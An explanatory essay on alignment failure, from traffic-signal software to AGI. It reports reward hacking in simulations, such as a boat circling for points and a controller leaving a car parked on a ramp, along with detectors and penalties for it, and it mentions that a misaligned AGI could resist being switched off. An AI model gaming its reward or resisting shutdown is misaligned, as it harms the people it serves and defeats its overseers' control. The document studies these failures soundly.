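# The Stakes of Alignment Failure, from Traffic Control to Artificial General Intelligence

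## What counts as an alignment failure, and what makes a system narrow or general?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue the goals their designers want them to pursue. An alignment failure, or misalignment, occurs when a system competently pursues something else. The damage depends on the system. A misaligned traffic-signal controller wastes people's time in traffic. Some researchers think a misaligned system that could plan and invent better than people might end human control of the world or human life. In 1951, Alan Turing raised the prospect of machines taking control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued at length that it could happen in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By 2023, heads of government were discussing it.

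### Misalignment, incapability, malfunction and misuse

*Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) calls a system misaligned if its goals are not the ones its designers want it to have. Dung counts a system as having a goal whenever attributing one to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. Usually this helps because the system reaches the same state from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. A chess program can therefore have the goal of capturing the opponent's queen without anyone assuming that it wants anything.

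The definition concerns goals, so a bad result is not always an alignment failure. Dung's example is a crude chess program that loses to mediocre opponents. Its designer meant it to win, and all its moves are directed at winning. It loses because it is bad at chess, so this is a case of incapability.

Traffic signals can go wrong in all of these ways. Suppose a city installs software to time the lights at a junction, and wants everyone to wait as little as possible. If a stadium empties and the queues stretch for a mile because the software cannot forecast crowds, that is incapability. If a detector under the road breaks and reports an empty lane, the cars in that lane never get a green light. This is an ordinary malfunction, and replacing the detector fixes it. If somebody breaks into the control room and holds the lights red to delay a police car, that is misuse, because the harm comes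 from what that person is trying to do.

Suppose instead that the city has set the software to maximise the speed of traffic on the main road, and the software does this by almost never giving the side street a green light. No part is broken and nobody has tampered with anything. The software is very good at what it does, but it is misaligned because that is not what the city wanted.

Dung distinguishes alignment from two broader aims. The first is making AI beneficial, which alignment doesn't guarantee, since a system perfectly aligned with a malicious designer can still do great harm. The second is control, which means getting good behaviour by any means. For example, a timer that forces a green light for the side street every two minutes would make the city's misaligned software behave tolerably without changing the software's goal.

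To tell misalignment from incapability, Dung asks whether a lack of skill could explain the behaviour. OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a place where it could go round in circles, repeatedly crashing into a wall and another boat, and collect more points than it could by racing properly. Racing properly is easier than finding that loop, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the behaviour. A weaker program might have missed the loop and raced. Dung concludes that when behaviour gets worse because ability has grown, the cause must be misalignment.

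If a small change in the wording of a request gets a much better answer from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that is another sign that the model had the ability all along. Dung therefore counts ChatGPT's confident falsehoods as misalignment too. This case is less clear than the boat, since some falsehoods surely come from ignorance, but it shows that misalignment has degrees. Producing answers that human raters like is close to, but not the same as, being helpful and honest. A chatbot that sought the raters' disapproval would be much more misaligned.

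The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of human control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, so a system can malfunction in this sense even when no part of it is broken.

### Rewards and proxies

The main-road example depends on what the city asked for. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, that request takes the form of a number called the reward. The software reads the situation (how many cars are in each lane), takes an action (switching the lights or leaving them) and receives a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the software's internal settings so that choices followed by high reward become more likely. The designers write the reward but not the rule for switching the lights, which the software learns over a great many simulated rush hours. *Characterizing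 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook description of reinforcement learning as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The aim is usually to maximize the total reward over time, so the software can learn to accept a queue now for a clear road later.

The number therefore has to represent what the designers want, which it often cannot do. The true objective is what they want, whether or not it can be measured, and the proxy reward is the measurable quantity they train the system on instead. Designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise, according to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The engineers of a recommender system, software that picks the next video or post for each user, may care about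 users' well-being but be unable to measure it, so they use clicks or viewing time. A city that wants shorter commutes may reward higher average speed. If monitoring every road is too costly, it may measure speeds only on highways, which can push congestion onto local streets.

Training searches for the behaviour with the highest proxy score *P*, while the designers care about the true score *T*. Using *P* in place of *T* does no harm as long as whatever raises *P* also raises *T*. When the behaviour that scores best on *P* scores poorly on *T*, researchers call it reward hacking. The circling boat is an example. Chatbots also learn partly from a proxy. Human raters rank sample answers, and training moves the model towards answers that rank highly.

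### From narrow to general

A narrow system acts in one domain with a fixed set of possible actions, while a general system acts competently across many domains, including ones it wasn't built for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks, and excludes self-driving cars as narrow.

A single line between narrow and general systems is too coarse for judging what a failure could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees, and they grade it from 0 to 5. A system at 1 has mastered a single task, such as one game. A system at 3 works across domains that call for different abilities, at 4 across most domains of human thinking, and at 5 across all of them. They also grade AI agents, which are systems that act towards goals with limited outside direction, on their autonomy,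 their power to affect their surroundings and the complexity of their goals. The length of an agent's plans is a rough measure of how complex its goals are. The table compares four familiar kinds of system on the features that matter most to the harm they could do.

| System | Domains | Actions available | Length of plans | Knowledge of the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-signal controller | One | Change the lights | Seconds to minutes | Vehicle counts from detectors |
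| Recommender | One | Choose and order items on a screen | Often the next click or viewing session | Records of what users watch and click |
| Self-driving car | Driving and navigation | Steer, brake, accelerate | One journey | Maps, traffic rules, nearby objects |
| AI agent of 2026 | Many | Write and run code, browse, operate other software | Projects of many steps | Broad knowledge from text, plus whatever it can look up |

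A system's generality does not determine its effect on its surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo driverless taxi 2 for generality but 4 for its effect on its surroundings, because it moves a heavy object among people and cannot undo a collision. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 3 for both when it has tools such as a web browser. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than people do, gets 1 for both, since its actions affect only the game. Generality also differs from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as the science journalist Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while the first large language models were general but not very good.

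A system's place in the table can also change when it is connected to other software, even if the underlying model stays the same. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of a language model that can describe an investment strategy on its own, but can carry out the trades once it is connected to the right software.

The last column matters more than it may seem. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and Musser notes that doing this well takes considerable knowledge of the world. A signal controller receives only vehicle counts, so no amount of training will lead it to a plan that involves the city council. A system trained on text about councils, budgets and passwords can form more kinds of plans, good and bad.

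In December 2026, general-purpose models write software, operate a computer, browse the web and solve research-level mathematics. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the top tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench. The same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Outside mathematicians had not yet examined it when the AGI Society wrote its paper.

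### Two meanings of artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of Astra's release that he personally thought "we're there" on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed that neither statement included a definition of AGI or a test for it.

There are many definitions of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper adapts psychological tests designed for people to measure ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Those models are now old, but their results show that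 a system can improve greatly overall and still lack a basic human ability.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI in terms of jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could pass every test an educated adult passes and still lack the specialist knowledge most jobs need, and Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI.

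Whether a system counts as general can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that existing systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. Of the five families of definition considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence of machines replacing workers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans altogether, arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way.

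Much of this can be set aside when assessing danger. Dung uses "AGI" for a system that could overpower humanity if that were its goal. Such a system might fail half of a psychologist's tests, but it would presumably need to surpass people in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion, hacking or science, and be reasonably competent in many others.

### Existential risk and stakes

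An existential risk is the risk of an outcome that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Dung considers two such outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, people survive but lose control over the world and their own societies.

"Loss of control" is a related but looser term. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition therefore includes cases where people may still recover. Misalignment is also only one possible cause. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

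Dung thinks misaligned AGI would be a new kind of technological danger. Aeroplanes and bombs do harm through accidents, which are usually limited in time and place, or through misuse, which requires people. A misaligned AGI could keep working against human interests with no human involved. It would also have reasons to resist being switched off if the instrumental convergence thesis is right that very different goals call for the same means.

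The stakes of a failure are how bad the outcome would be if it happened, which is a separate matter from how likely it is. Dung draws a comparison with fire insurance, which can be worth buying even though the house will very probably never burn down. If the chance of losing a 300,000-dollar house is one in a thousand each year, the average loss is 300 dollars a year, and a sensible owner may pay more than that to be rid of the risk. With the misaligned signal controller, some failure is close to certain, but the harm is a few minutes' delay a day. Dung argues that both the stakes and the probability rise as systems become more capable, because failures do more harm and alignment gets harder. Insurers can count past fires, but there are no past AGIs to count, so estimates of the probability have to come from argument, from the behaviour of weaker systems and from the judgement of people who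 study them.

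## What happens when a traffic controller is trained on the wrong measure?

The best-studied misaligned traffic controller exists only in simulation. Pan and colleagues trained software to drive a few cars among simulated human drivers, and rewarded it for high average speed although they wanted short journeys. With a small neural network, the software merged its car from an on-ramp onto the highway. With a larger one, it kept the car stopped on the ramp.

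### The car on the ramp

The experiment used Flow, a program for training software to control cars, which runs on the traffic simulator SUMO. The simulated human drivers follow a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, which makes them go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The trained software controls the other cars. It sets each car's acceleration using the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. Researchers call the rule that turns these observations into actions a policy. A neural network stores the policy, and a network with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can represent more complicated policies.

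The true objective was a short average commute with little acceleration, but the proxy reward replaced commute time with average velocity. Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on the proxy and then scored each on the true objective. The smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly, while the larger ones learned not to merge, so cars already on the highway didn't have to make room.

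This raises the average because highway cars far outnumber ramp cars. A similar simulated ramp in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has 1,500 to 2,500 vehicles an hour on the highway and 300 on the ramp.

In an invented example, twenty highway cars and one ramp car each have 3 km to travel. If the ramp car merges, everyone drives at 27 metres per second (m/s), and the average trip takes 111 seconds. If the ramp car stays parked, the other twenty drive at 30 m/s and finish in 100 seconds. The proxy, average speed, then improves to 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6 m/s while all 21 cars are on the road. But the true objective, average trip time, gets worse. If the ramp car is still parked after 600 seconds, and those seconds count as its trip so far, the average trip is (20 × 100 + 600) / 21 = 124 seconds.

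The two measures diverge because a parked car's speed stays at zero however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing. If the software held the ramp car for less than about 233 seconds and then let it join without slowing anyone, average commute time would improve along with average speed. So even software trained on the true objective would make one driver wait almost four minutes to shorten the commutes of the other twenty. Average commute time is a better measure than average speed, but it doesn't account for fairness to the driver on the ramp.

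The change from merging to parking was sudden. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, meaning that past some threshold of capability the behaviour changes in kind, the proxy score jumps and the true score drops. Part of the abruptness surely comes from the task, since a car either merges or it doesn't. But sudden changes are still a problem for anyone who tests small versions of a system and extends the trend to larger ones, because the small versions show little sign of what will happen.

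### Nine faulty rewards

The ramp was one of nine cases. The others involved more traffic tasks, a simulated city choosing Covid-19 restrictions, the Atari game Riverraid, and a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin. Pan and colleagues sorted the nine faulty proxies into three kinds:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. The city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration (to reduce emissions), but the reward hardly penalises acceleration.
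- **Ontological misspecification:** the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, as when average velocity stands for lack of congestion.
- **Scope misspecification:** the proxy measures the right sort of thing in too small an area or over too short a time, as when the reward counts only velocities near the merge.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did larger networks do worse on the true objective? | Phase transition? |
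|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity counted only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Covid-19 | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
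| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, four of those five through a phase transition. Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to misalignment, compared with three of the four ontological ones. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a designer's mistakes are less likely to cause misalignment when the proxy includes the right quantities.

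In Riverraid, greater capability actually helped. The player flies a plane over a river and scores points mainly by shooting enemies. The proxy instead rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible with as little shooting as possible, which the researchers called a "pacifist run". Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. The proxy was wrong about how to play, but flying well served both scores. (Some of the trained players also found a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game went on, which is a very safe way to fly.)

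Two of the five failures depend heavily on what counts as the true objective. In the Covid-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there was much sign of infection in hospitals. They kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The policy counts as misaligned because early restrictions are politically damaging, but many people would choose it anyway.

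In the stranger insulin case, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true objective was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, even after allowing for the emergency visits it avoided. Later researchers made cost the proxy and health the true objective, and again got a misaligned policy. People have to decide which objective they want, because a simulator can only show that the two conflict.

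### Other kinds of capability

A bigger network does not always make a more capable system, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in one environment.

In the traffic simulation, the researchers varied how finely the software could control acceleration by rounding its choices to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With smaller steps, the proxy score stayed about the same but the true score fell. In the Covid-19 simulation, they gave the software better information by testing more of the population at random. The proxy score again stayed about the same, and the true score fell slightly.

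The third kind of capability was training time. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, longer training at first improved both the proxy and true scores, then made the true score worse. Larger networks had done no harm with this kind of proxy. A reward that works well as one kind of capability increases can therefore fail as another does.

### Could a detector have caught it?

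In real traffic, an operator may rarely or never measure the true objective. In the second half of the study, Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether software could spot a bad policy without the true score. They gave each detector a trusted policy, one that people had checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best possible. The detector compared the actions that the trusted and unknown policies would probably take in the same situations, and treated a large difference as a warning.

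The usual score for such a detector is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing scores 50%. The ramp case had 23 policies, seven of them bad. Two detectors that averaged the differences over time scored 52.7% and 55.4% on it, and a third that used the range of the differences instead scored 71.4%.

The third detector also did best on the Covid-19 policies, at 88.1%. But when the reward counted only velocities near the merge, it scored 57.1%, while the other two each scored 74.6%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and an operator would not know beforehand which one to trust. The test was easier than real monitoring, because the researchers left out any policy they could not clearly label good or bad.

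### Correlated proxies

Average speed was a reasonable choice of reward, because fast traffic usually means short commutes on an ordinary highway. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation.

The everyday definition, a high proxy score with a poor true score, has two problems. It covers a designer who rewarded the exact opposite of what they wanted, which is a mistake rather than a hacked proxy, and it doesn't specify how poor the true score has to be. Laidlaw and colleagues solve both with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that already exists. In traffic, this is a network trained to imitate the simulated human drivers.

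Under their definition, a reward *P* is a correlated proxy for the true reward *T* if the two have a correlation *r* above zero across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Elsewhere they may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for *P* earns less of *T* than the base policy does. The parked car meets both conditions. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes in human traffic, but the software does worse than human drivers by creating a situation that they almost never create.

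Pan and colleagues had also found a negative correlation in the ramp case and positive ones in the other environments. This is compatible with the result from Laidlaw and colleagues, because a correlation depends on the situations examined. Pan and colleagues looked at whole runs of policies being trained on the proxy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues looked at single moments of human-like driving. A designer who checked average speed against records of ordinary traffic would have found nothing wrong with it.

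The remedy follows from the definition: reward the proxy, but charge the software for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the departure with a quantity called the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each situation and action, take the new policy's share of time there divided by the base policy's share. Average that ratio over the new policy's time and subtract one. They prove that

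gain in *T* ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in *P* − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)],

where each gain is relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of that reward. The proof assumes that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that *r* is 0.8 and that human drivers leave a car stopped on the ramp 0.1% of the time. A policy that does so half the time has a ratio of 500 in that situation, and χ² is about 249. The penalty is 0.6 × √249, or about 9.5 standard deviations, which no likely gain in speed would offset. A policy that only raises the share of some common situation from 10% to 20% gets a penalty of about 0.2. The software can still drive better than people in familiar ways, but it is heavily penalized for parking cars on the ramp.

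The table gives the median true scores from their experiments. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better. The penalty column uses the best of several variants for each task.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
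| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In traffic, the software trained on the proxy alone scored 25 times as badly as software that imitated human drivers. The penalty prevented this and recovered about 84% of the improvement available from training on the true objective. The figure for insulin is similar, but for Covid-19 it is only about 21%, perhaps because the Covid-19 proxy omits political cost and staying close to past policies replaces only some of the missing information.

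Chatbot training already uses a related penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions rather than the situations they lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues use the insulin task to show why this can fail. Giving slightly less insulin each time differs only slightly from the base policy at every step, but over days it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ for software that acts over many steps.

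The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. In traffic, the most successful setting gave the −1.15 in the table, but a quarter of that strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the right setting is harder to find outside a laboratory, where designers generally use a proxy because they can't measure the true score. Laidlaw and colleagues could measure it, so they were able to pick the setting that scored best.

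### Later repairs

Liu and colleagues train the software against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy and an assumed correlation, *r*, between the two. Their policies did better than the earlier remedy in these worst cases and stayed competitive on the actual true reward. They also found that the earlier method still let traffic policies reach situations the base policy never reached, partly because the network that estimates how unusual a situation is had too little training. Their own method needs a value for *r*, which nobody knows in practice.

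Another approach is to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a faulty reward, then compare its complete runs with those of a reference policy and record which run is preferable. The method uses these preferences to learn a correction, mostly by lowering the reward for behaviour that had scored too well. On the traffic, Covid-19 and insulin tasks, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy. In traffic, though, the method at first did no better than learning a reward from comparisons alone. The preferences came from the true reward with some random error, so the experiment does not test whether people would consistently judge six months of lockdowns or 20 days of insulin doses.

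In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested whether a language model, Google's Gemini 3, could write the right reward for Covid-19, insulin and highway tasks. Even with an extremely detailed description of the objective, the model often wrote a reward no better aligned than one it wrote without any description. Asking for preferences between imagined outcomes and calculating the reward's weights from the answers produced better-aligned rewards.

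Optimisers have since improved. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) used language models to search for policies on the same three tasks. With the same amount of simulated experience, they found much better traffic and insulin policies than reinforcement learning did. This is welcome if the reward is right, but the 2022 results suggest that a better search can make outcomes worse if the reward is wrong.

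### From the simulator to the road

In a simulator, researchers can change the reward or the size of the network while keeping the road the same, then measure the true score more completely than any city could. The results are good evidence that a reasonable-looking reward can lead to a parked car, and that a more capable learner can park the car when a less capable one would not.

Neither study measures how often such failures happen on real roads. Pan and colleagues wrote faulty rewards on purpose, so five failures in nine is not a real-world failure rate. Laidlaw and colleagues chose training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur without their penalty.

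Researchers have also run into the problem by accident. In *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018), a controlled car learned to block vehicles from entering on one route so that traffic on the other could go extremely fast. The blocked vehicles had not yet entered the simulation, so their speeds didn't count. The researchers added penalties for stopped and nearly stopped vehicles. A real city could also fail to count waiting vehicles if its detectors sat beyond the point where the queue formed, and real people would be delayed.

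Deployment differs from simulation because real people respond to the controller. Simulated drivers follow a fixed formula, so they wait behind a parked car for as long as the program runs. Real drivers complain or find another way round, and real traffic systems have safeguards. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an imaginary deployment of a Flow policy to smooth stop-and-go traffic at a freeway exit. In this invented history, stakeholders complain, and the operators add new measures and change the specification several times. A simulation that ends after a few hundred steps with the reward unchanged includes none of these complaints or revisions.

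## How much harm can a narrow system do?

Narrow systems have held up ambulances, kept sick people out of medical programmes and helped cause two air crashes that killed 346 people. The damage depends less on how many kinds of task a system can do than on what it is connected to and how soon somebody can stop it. Several of the systems below contain no AI, but each automated a single job, and narrow AI can fail in the same ways.

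### When traffic stops

The worst thing a signal controller can do is show green to two streams of cars whose paths cross. To guard against this, every signalled intersection has a separate piece of hardware, the conflict monitor, which overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition, according to MARC (2023), the regional planning council for Kansas City. The monitor stores a list of lights that may be on together and compares it with the voltages going to the lamps. If two conflicting greens last about half a second, it sets the whole intersection flashing. Under TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*, the Texas state guide, all the lights should flash red, so that every driver stops and takes a turn. The flashing continues until a technician fixes the fault, according to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* (2021), a help page for residents of a Colorado county.

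This malfunction affects the users of one junction and usually just delays them. Whatever the cause, the monitor would stop the controller, whether it had a burnt-out relay or had learned in training that two conflicting greens raise the average speed. But the monitor reacts only to combinations that are not on its list of permitted ones. A misaligned controller that almost never gives the side street a green shows no forbidden combination, so it could go on for months. The monitor also checks voltages, not what drivers see, so it would miss a signal head that has turned so that its green faces the wrong road. Jefferson County notes that accidents and strong winds occasionally cause this.

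On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. More than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. The blackout produced many of these requests at once, and the cars waited in the road for answers.

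KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose that all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, so they could answer 140 a minute. If 200 a minute came in, the backlog would grow by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait more than four minutes. The response time and request rate are invented, but they show how a service that copes easily on an ordinary day can fall behind quickly when demand exceeds its capacity by less than half.

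At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over, but people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. The taxis were running again on the afternoon of 21 December (Friedman, 2025, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*). Waymo then sent its whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they hesitate less.

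This was a failure of capability, not alignment, because the cars could not always handle situations on their own and the company could not answer all their requests. The designers assumed that a car should stop and request help when it cannot resolve a situation. That is sensible for one car, but much less sensible for a fleet in which every car runs the same software and meets the same problem on the same evening. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Such a jam is hard to untangle with a system that treats each car as independent.

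The company says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. That may well be right, despite what happened in the blackout. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on most days and still fail all at once, which thousands of separate human drivers rarely do.

The nationwide grounding of US flights on 13 November 2026 was much larger, and nobody has attributed it to AI. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) gives the account that Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), presented to Congress. Technicians failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. When they tried again on 13 November, one of them forced the installation through even though a flaw in the fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring properly. The router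 set off a flood of messages across the network, and radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

The network disruption began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA halted flights "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026) reports that the order lasted from 3:54 to 8:15. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order took effect, and all landed safely. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights, but the FAA says the stop did not cause all of the cancellations.

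This was an ordinary malfunction. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) calls the nationwide ground stop the longest in 25 years and reports that the government found no sign of a cyberattack or of a link to other outages that month. The FAA is introducing an AI system to predict problems in the sky, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the system had nothing to do with the failure (ABC News, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out*, 2026).

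The grounding worked like the flashing red light, but on a national scale. When controllers can't trust their instruments, they keep aircraft safely on the ground and use the equipment that still works to land the rest. The grounding ruined many people's weekends but, as far as the reports show, injured nobody. Somebody had to decide long beforehand that the country would accept that disruption.

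### Wrong measures in hospitals and markets

The clearest alignment failure among these cases caused no visible disruption. US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as specialist nurses and more appointments, to people with complicated illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, but the software predicted which patients would cost the most in the coming year, because bills are easy to count and sick people usually have large ones.

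The software predicted costs well and did not use race as an input. But Black patients cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because they had less access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. At the score for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that if the programme had selected equally sick patients at equal rates, the Black share of automatic enrolments would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

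The software used cost as a proxy for need, which is ontological misspecification in the classification from the driving experiments. The fix was to change what the software predicted, since predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. The researchers approached the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. When the software instead predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

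The number of people this harmed is uncertain. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million Americans a year, but that figure covers many products, and the study did not track what happened to patients who missed the programme. The fault lasted for years, since the patient records ran from 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in October 2019. No alarm could have gone off, because the software was doing what its makers had built it to do. Outside researchers found the fault because they obtained both the scores and the patients' medical records and could compare them.

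A financial market can go wrong much faster. On 6 May 2010, US share prices, which had already been falling, dropped a further 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of the two US market regulators, describes how an investment firm began at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The firm used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

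The rule treated volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, which is usually reasonable. But high-speed trading firms began passing the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. The program responded to the higher volume by selling more. An earlier sale of similar size had taken over five hours, and this one took about 20 minutes. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's safeguard halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

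Individual shares had no such safeguard, and some kept falling for several more minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their value moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards, and the regulators later introduced trading pauses for individual shares too.

The selling program has the main feature of an alignment failure, since it competently hit a target that differed from what its users wanted, which was presumably to sell without crashing the price. But it followed a fixed rule and had learned nothing. It was also probably not the whole cause. The company that ran the futures exchange disputed the regulators' emphasis on this one sale, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he intended to cancel,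 including on the day of the crash. So the flash crash was partly misalignment and partly misuse, and nobody has established how much of the fall was due to each.

### Narrow does not mean low stakes

A narrow system can kill hundreds of people, although none of these failures is known to have killed anyone. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight software included a function that pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a false reading made the function push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, about four and a half months after the first. The US authorities allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the software to compare two sensors and to leave the pilots able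 to overpower it. The function was narrower than most systems and involved no AI, but poor design made its malfunction lethal.

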